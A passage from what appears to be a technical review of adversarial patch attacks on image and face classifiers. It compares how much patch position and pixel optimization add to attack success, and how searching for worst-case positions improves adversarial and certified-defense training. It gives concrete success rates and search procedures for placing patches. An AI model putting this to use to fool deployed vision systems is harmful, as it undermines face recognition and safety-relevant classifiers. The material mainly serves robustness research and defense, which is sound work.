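| ImageNet, random | 91.6 | 93.5 | 98.1 | 99.7 |
| ImageNet, learned | 96.3 | 96.9 | 99.7 | 99.8 |

Learned positions helped in every case, most with 2% patches on faces, where they added 17.6 percentage points to the attack success rate. With 10% patches on faces, random positions already worked on nearly every image, so learned positions added only 3 points, though this cut the share of failed attacks from 3.5% to 0.5%. An adversarially trained classifier resists far more patches, so position could matter more for large patches against such a classifier.

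Patch size had a larger effect than position. Doubling the area from 1% to 2% of a face raised the success rate at random positions by 23.4 points, while learning the position of a 1% patch raised it by 10.9 points. But many random positions already work well for the attack. The success rate ranged from below 10% to 73.9% across the 25 fixed positions that Li and Ji tested on faces.

*Simultaneously Optimizing Perturbations and Positions for Black-box Adversarial Patch Attacks* comes closest to comparing position and pixels directly. It tests attacks on three face recognition networks without access to their weights. The percentage of faces attacked successfully, averaged over targeted and untargeted attacks, was 42% and 47% for two methods that changed only the pixels, 39% for one that only moved a ready-made sticker, and 55% to 66% for three that changed both.

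By this measure position matters almost as much as pixels, but the black-box setting puts pixel optimization at a disadvantage. One of the pixel methods relied on patches made for other networks, and the other had to estimate its gradients from thousands of queries. An attacker with the true gradients could improve the pixels much more. A developer training a classifier has those gradients, so position and pixels probably aren't as close in importance in adversarial training.

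The two effects do not simply add up, because position and pixels depend on each other. In the paper's experiments, patterns optimized near an eye or eyebrow came to resemble that feature.

A second experiment in the paper suggests that always choosing the same kind of position is risky. After adversarial training, the success rate of Li and Ji's generator fell by 49 to 75 points on three face recognition networks. The success rate of the paper's own attack, which places patches on the face but away from the facial features, changed by less than 3 points. The paper attributes this to the fact that the generator tends to put patches on the eyes, nose and mouth, which makes its attacks easier to learn to resist. It is not entirely clear which patches each network trained on, and the two attacks also produce different pixels. But the explanation is plausible, and it suggests that training with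 a search that keeps choosing the same places could leave a network vulnerable to patches elsewhere in the image.

### The best position for a fixed patch

*Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Selection and Location* changes a patch's position but not its pixels in its PatchMap dataset. Its 50 × 50 patch fooled a ResNet-50 on 39% of ImageNet photographs when placed at random, but on 84% when placed at the best position for each photograph. For a patch half as wide, the figures were 19% and 79%.

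The gap is so large partly because the attacker gets many attempts. A 50 × 50 patch moved two pixels at a time across a 224 × 224 image has 7,744 possible positions, and only one has to succeed. Optimizing the pixels may still matter more than optimizing the position. Li and Ji's patches, which were about the same size and placed at random, succeeded on 98.1% of ImageNet photographs, though against a different network.

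The smallest patches in PatchMap are 10 × 10 pixels, and 69% of images had a position where one of them worked. The paper gives their area as 2% of the image, but 100 of 50,176 pixels is 0.2%. This result is therefore not directly comparable with attacks that use 2% patches, which are ten times larger.

The size of the dataset is also unclear. Testing every planned combination of photograph, patch, size and position would take almost 15 billion forward passes, even excluding positions where the patch extends beyond the edge. The paper reports about 110 million, less than 1% of that, so the maps can cover only a small part of the combinations. A few thousand photographs would still be enough to establish a gap between 39% and 84%.

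The paper also tests a way of choosing positions that needs little computation. A segmentation network estimates the probability that each pixel belongs to an object rather than the background, and the attacker places the patch where these probabilities have the highest total. This raised the success rate on the ResNet-50 from 39% to 46%, far short of the 84% that the best positions allow. The most damaging positions were mostly on the object, but many other positions on the object did much less harm, so locating the object is not enough to find the best place for the patch.

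Against the ResNet-50 adversarially trained on faint changes, the same method raised the success rate from 36% to 39%. The paper concludes that robust training alone is not enough to stop a well-placed patch, but the result does not show how well training on patches would work.

*Jacks of All Trades, Masters Of None* (2020) found that position hardly mattered for patches optimized over many random transformations. It compared random placement with placement in the most and least salient parts of the image, meaning those whose pixels influence the classifier most and least. Placing the patch in salient regions gave a slight advantage that was not statistically significant. Patches trained at random positions lost little effectiveness wherever the attacker placed them. Using a patch in the same kind of place where it was trained mattered more.

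This is compatible with the PatchMap results. A patch optimized over random positions has to work almost anywhere, so it gains less from a good position than a patch made for one spot. Saliency and the segmentation network are also only rough guides to the worst position in a particular image. An attacker who tries every position on each image can exploit weak spots that neither guide would reveal.

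### Position search without pixel optimization

Wei and colleagues trained face classifiers on stickers with a fixed pattern, so any benefit of their search must come from position. They tested the classifiers with several attacks that also look for good sticker positions, including RHDE, which uses an evolutionary search independent of their method. RHDE fooled an ordinarily trained FaceNet on 42.2% of faces. Training on stickers at random positions reduced this to 21.2%, and training on searched positions reduced it to 4.5%.

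The difference was even larger against the strongest attack on the ordinary FaceNet, which succeeded 84.3% of the time without a defense, 59.4% after training at random positions and 1.6% after training at searched positions. However, that attack is based on the same model of vulnerable positions as the training, which may favour the defense. On a second network, ArcFace, training at random positions reduced RHDE's success rate from 43.7% to 12.8%, and training at searched positions reduced it to 7.8%.

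Much of the benefit came from searching several weak regions of the face at once. When the search used one cluster of positions instead of five, RHDE succeeded on 12.9% of faces against the trained FaceNet. With three clusters the rate was 4.8%, almost the same as with five, and using 10 or 15 brought no further improvement. Even a single cluster did better than random positions.

Blank masks have no pattern to optimize. The certified defense PatchCleanser can guarantee its answer only if the classifier is right under every pair of its masks. Developers usually train the classifier for this with masks at random positions. Saha, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Image Classifier Training for Improved Certified Robust Defense against Adversarial Patches*, instead trained on the pair of masks that raised the loss most, which they found with an approximate search called Greedy Cutout.

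They used two sets of masks for images of 224 × 224 pixels: nine large masks of 100 × 100 pixels and 36 small ones of 69 × 69. A set of n masks has n(n + 1)/2 different pairs, including each mask paired with itself. Trying every pair takes 45 forward passes per image at each training step with the large masks and 666 with the small ones.

The basic version of Greedy Cutout searches in two rounds. It tries every mask alone and keeps the one with the highest loss, then tries each of the others as a second mask alongside it. This takes 2n − 1 forward passes for n masks, or 17 for the large masks and 71 for the small ones. If another mask has a higher loss on its own, the search can miss a pair of masks that do little harm separately but together hide everything useful.

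A version with both sizes reduces the number of passes further, because four small masks together cover each large one:

1. Try the nine large masks and keep the worst.
2. Try the four small masks that cover this large one, and keep the worst.
3. With that small mask in place, try the nine large masks as a second mask and keep the worst.
4. With the first small mask still in place, try the four small masks that cover the second large one, and keep the worst.

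The search needs no gradients and takes 26 forward passes, 13 in each of its two rounds. The classifier then trains on two copies of the image, one with the two large masks and one with the two small ones.

On ImageNet, with a vision transformer and a patch covering 3% of the image, training with masks in the worst positions raised certified accuracy from 58.1% to 62.3% and lowered accuracy on clean images from 83.1% to 82.0%. The 58.1% baseline came from the usual training with random masks, which are larger than the defense's own. When Saha and colleagues trained on random pairs of the defense's own masks, certified accuracy was 58.3%, so almost all of the gain came from choosing the worst positions rather than from changing the masks' size.

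The gain depended on the patch size and the dataset. For 1% patches on ImageNet, the same transformer's certified accuracy rose only from 65.2% to 65.6%. The largest gains were on photographs of house numbers (SVHN), where a ResNet improved from 55.5% to 67.5% against 2.4% patches. Masking part of a digit can make it look like another digit, so training on the worst positions may be especially useful there.

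Saha and colleagues also compared several ways of choosing the masks. The table gives the ResNet's certified accuracy in percent with the 36 small masks, for 3% patches on ImageNet and 2.4% patches on the other datasets.

| Masks in training | Extra passes per image | ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0 | 50.3 | 77.1 | 56.7 |
| Guided by Grad-CAM | 4 | 51.1 | 79.6 | 55.8 |
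| Two-round search, both sizes | 26 | 56.6 | 84.3 | 67.5 |
| Two-round search, small masks | 71 | 57.6 | 84.9 | 69.5 |
| All pairs of small masks | 666 | not tested | 85.1 | 69.3 |

The Grad-CAM maps described earlier were a poor substitute for measuring the loss, but an approximate search was nearly as good as trying every pair of masks. With the vision transformer on CIFAR-10, trying every pair of small masks gave a certified accuracy of 89.5%, lower than the 92.0% from the 26-pass search. The exact worst masks may sometimes hide so much of the image that the classifier can learn little from it, although a difference between training runs could also explain the gap.

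The experiment by Saha and colleagues is the clearest evidence that searching for positions improves training. PatchCleanser's certificate comes from checking every pair of masks, so a weak test attack cannot have exaggerated the gain. Search also helped all three kinds of network they tried. But blank masks have no pixels to optimize, so the experiment doesn't show how search compares with more steps of pixel optimization.

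Saha and colleagues' comparison of searched and random masks doesn't settle whether the search is worth the extra computation. Training on two masked copies of an image takes the equivalent of six forward passes, and the search adds 26, so each epoch needs about five times as much computation as with random masks. They fine-tuned for ten epochs in both cases. A fair comparison would give random masks about 50 epochs, or ten epochs with several random pairs of masks per image.
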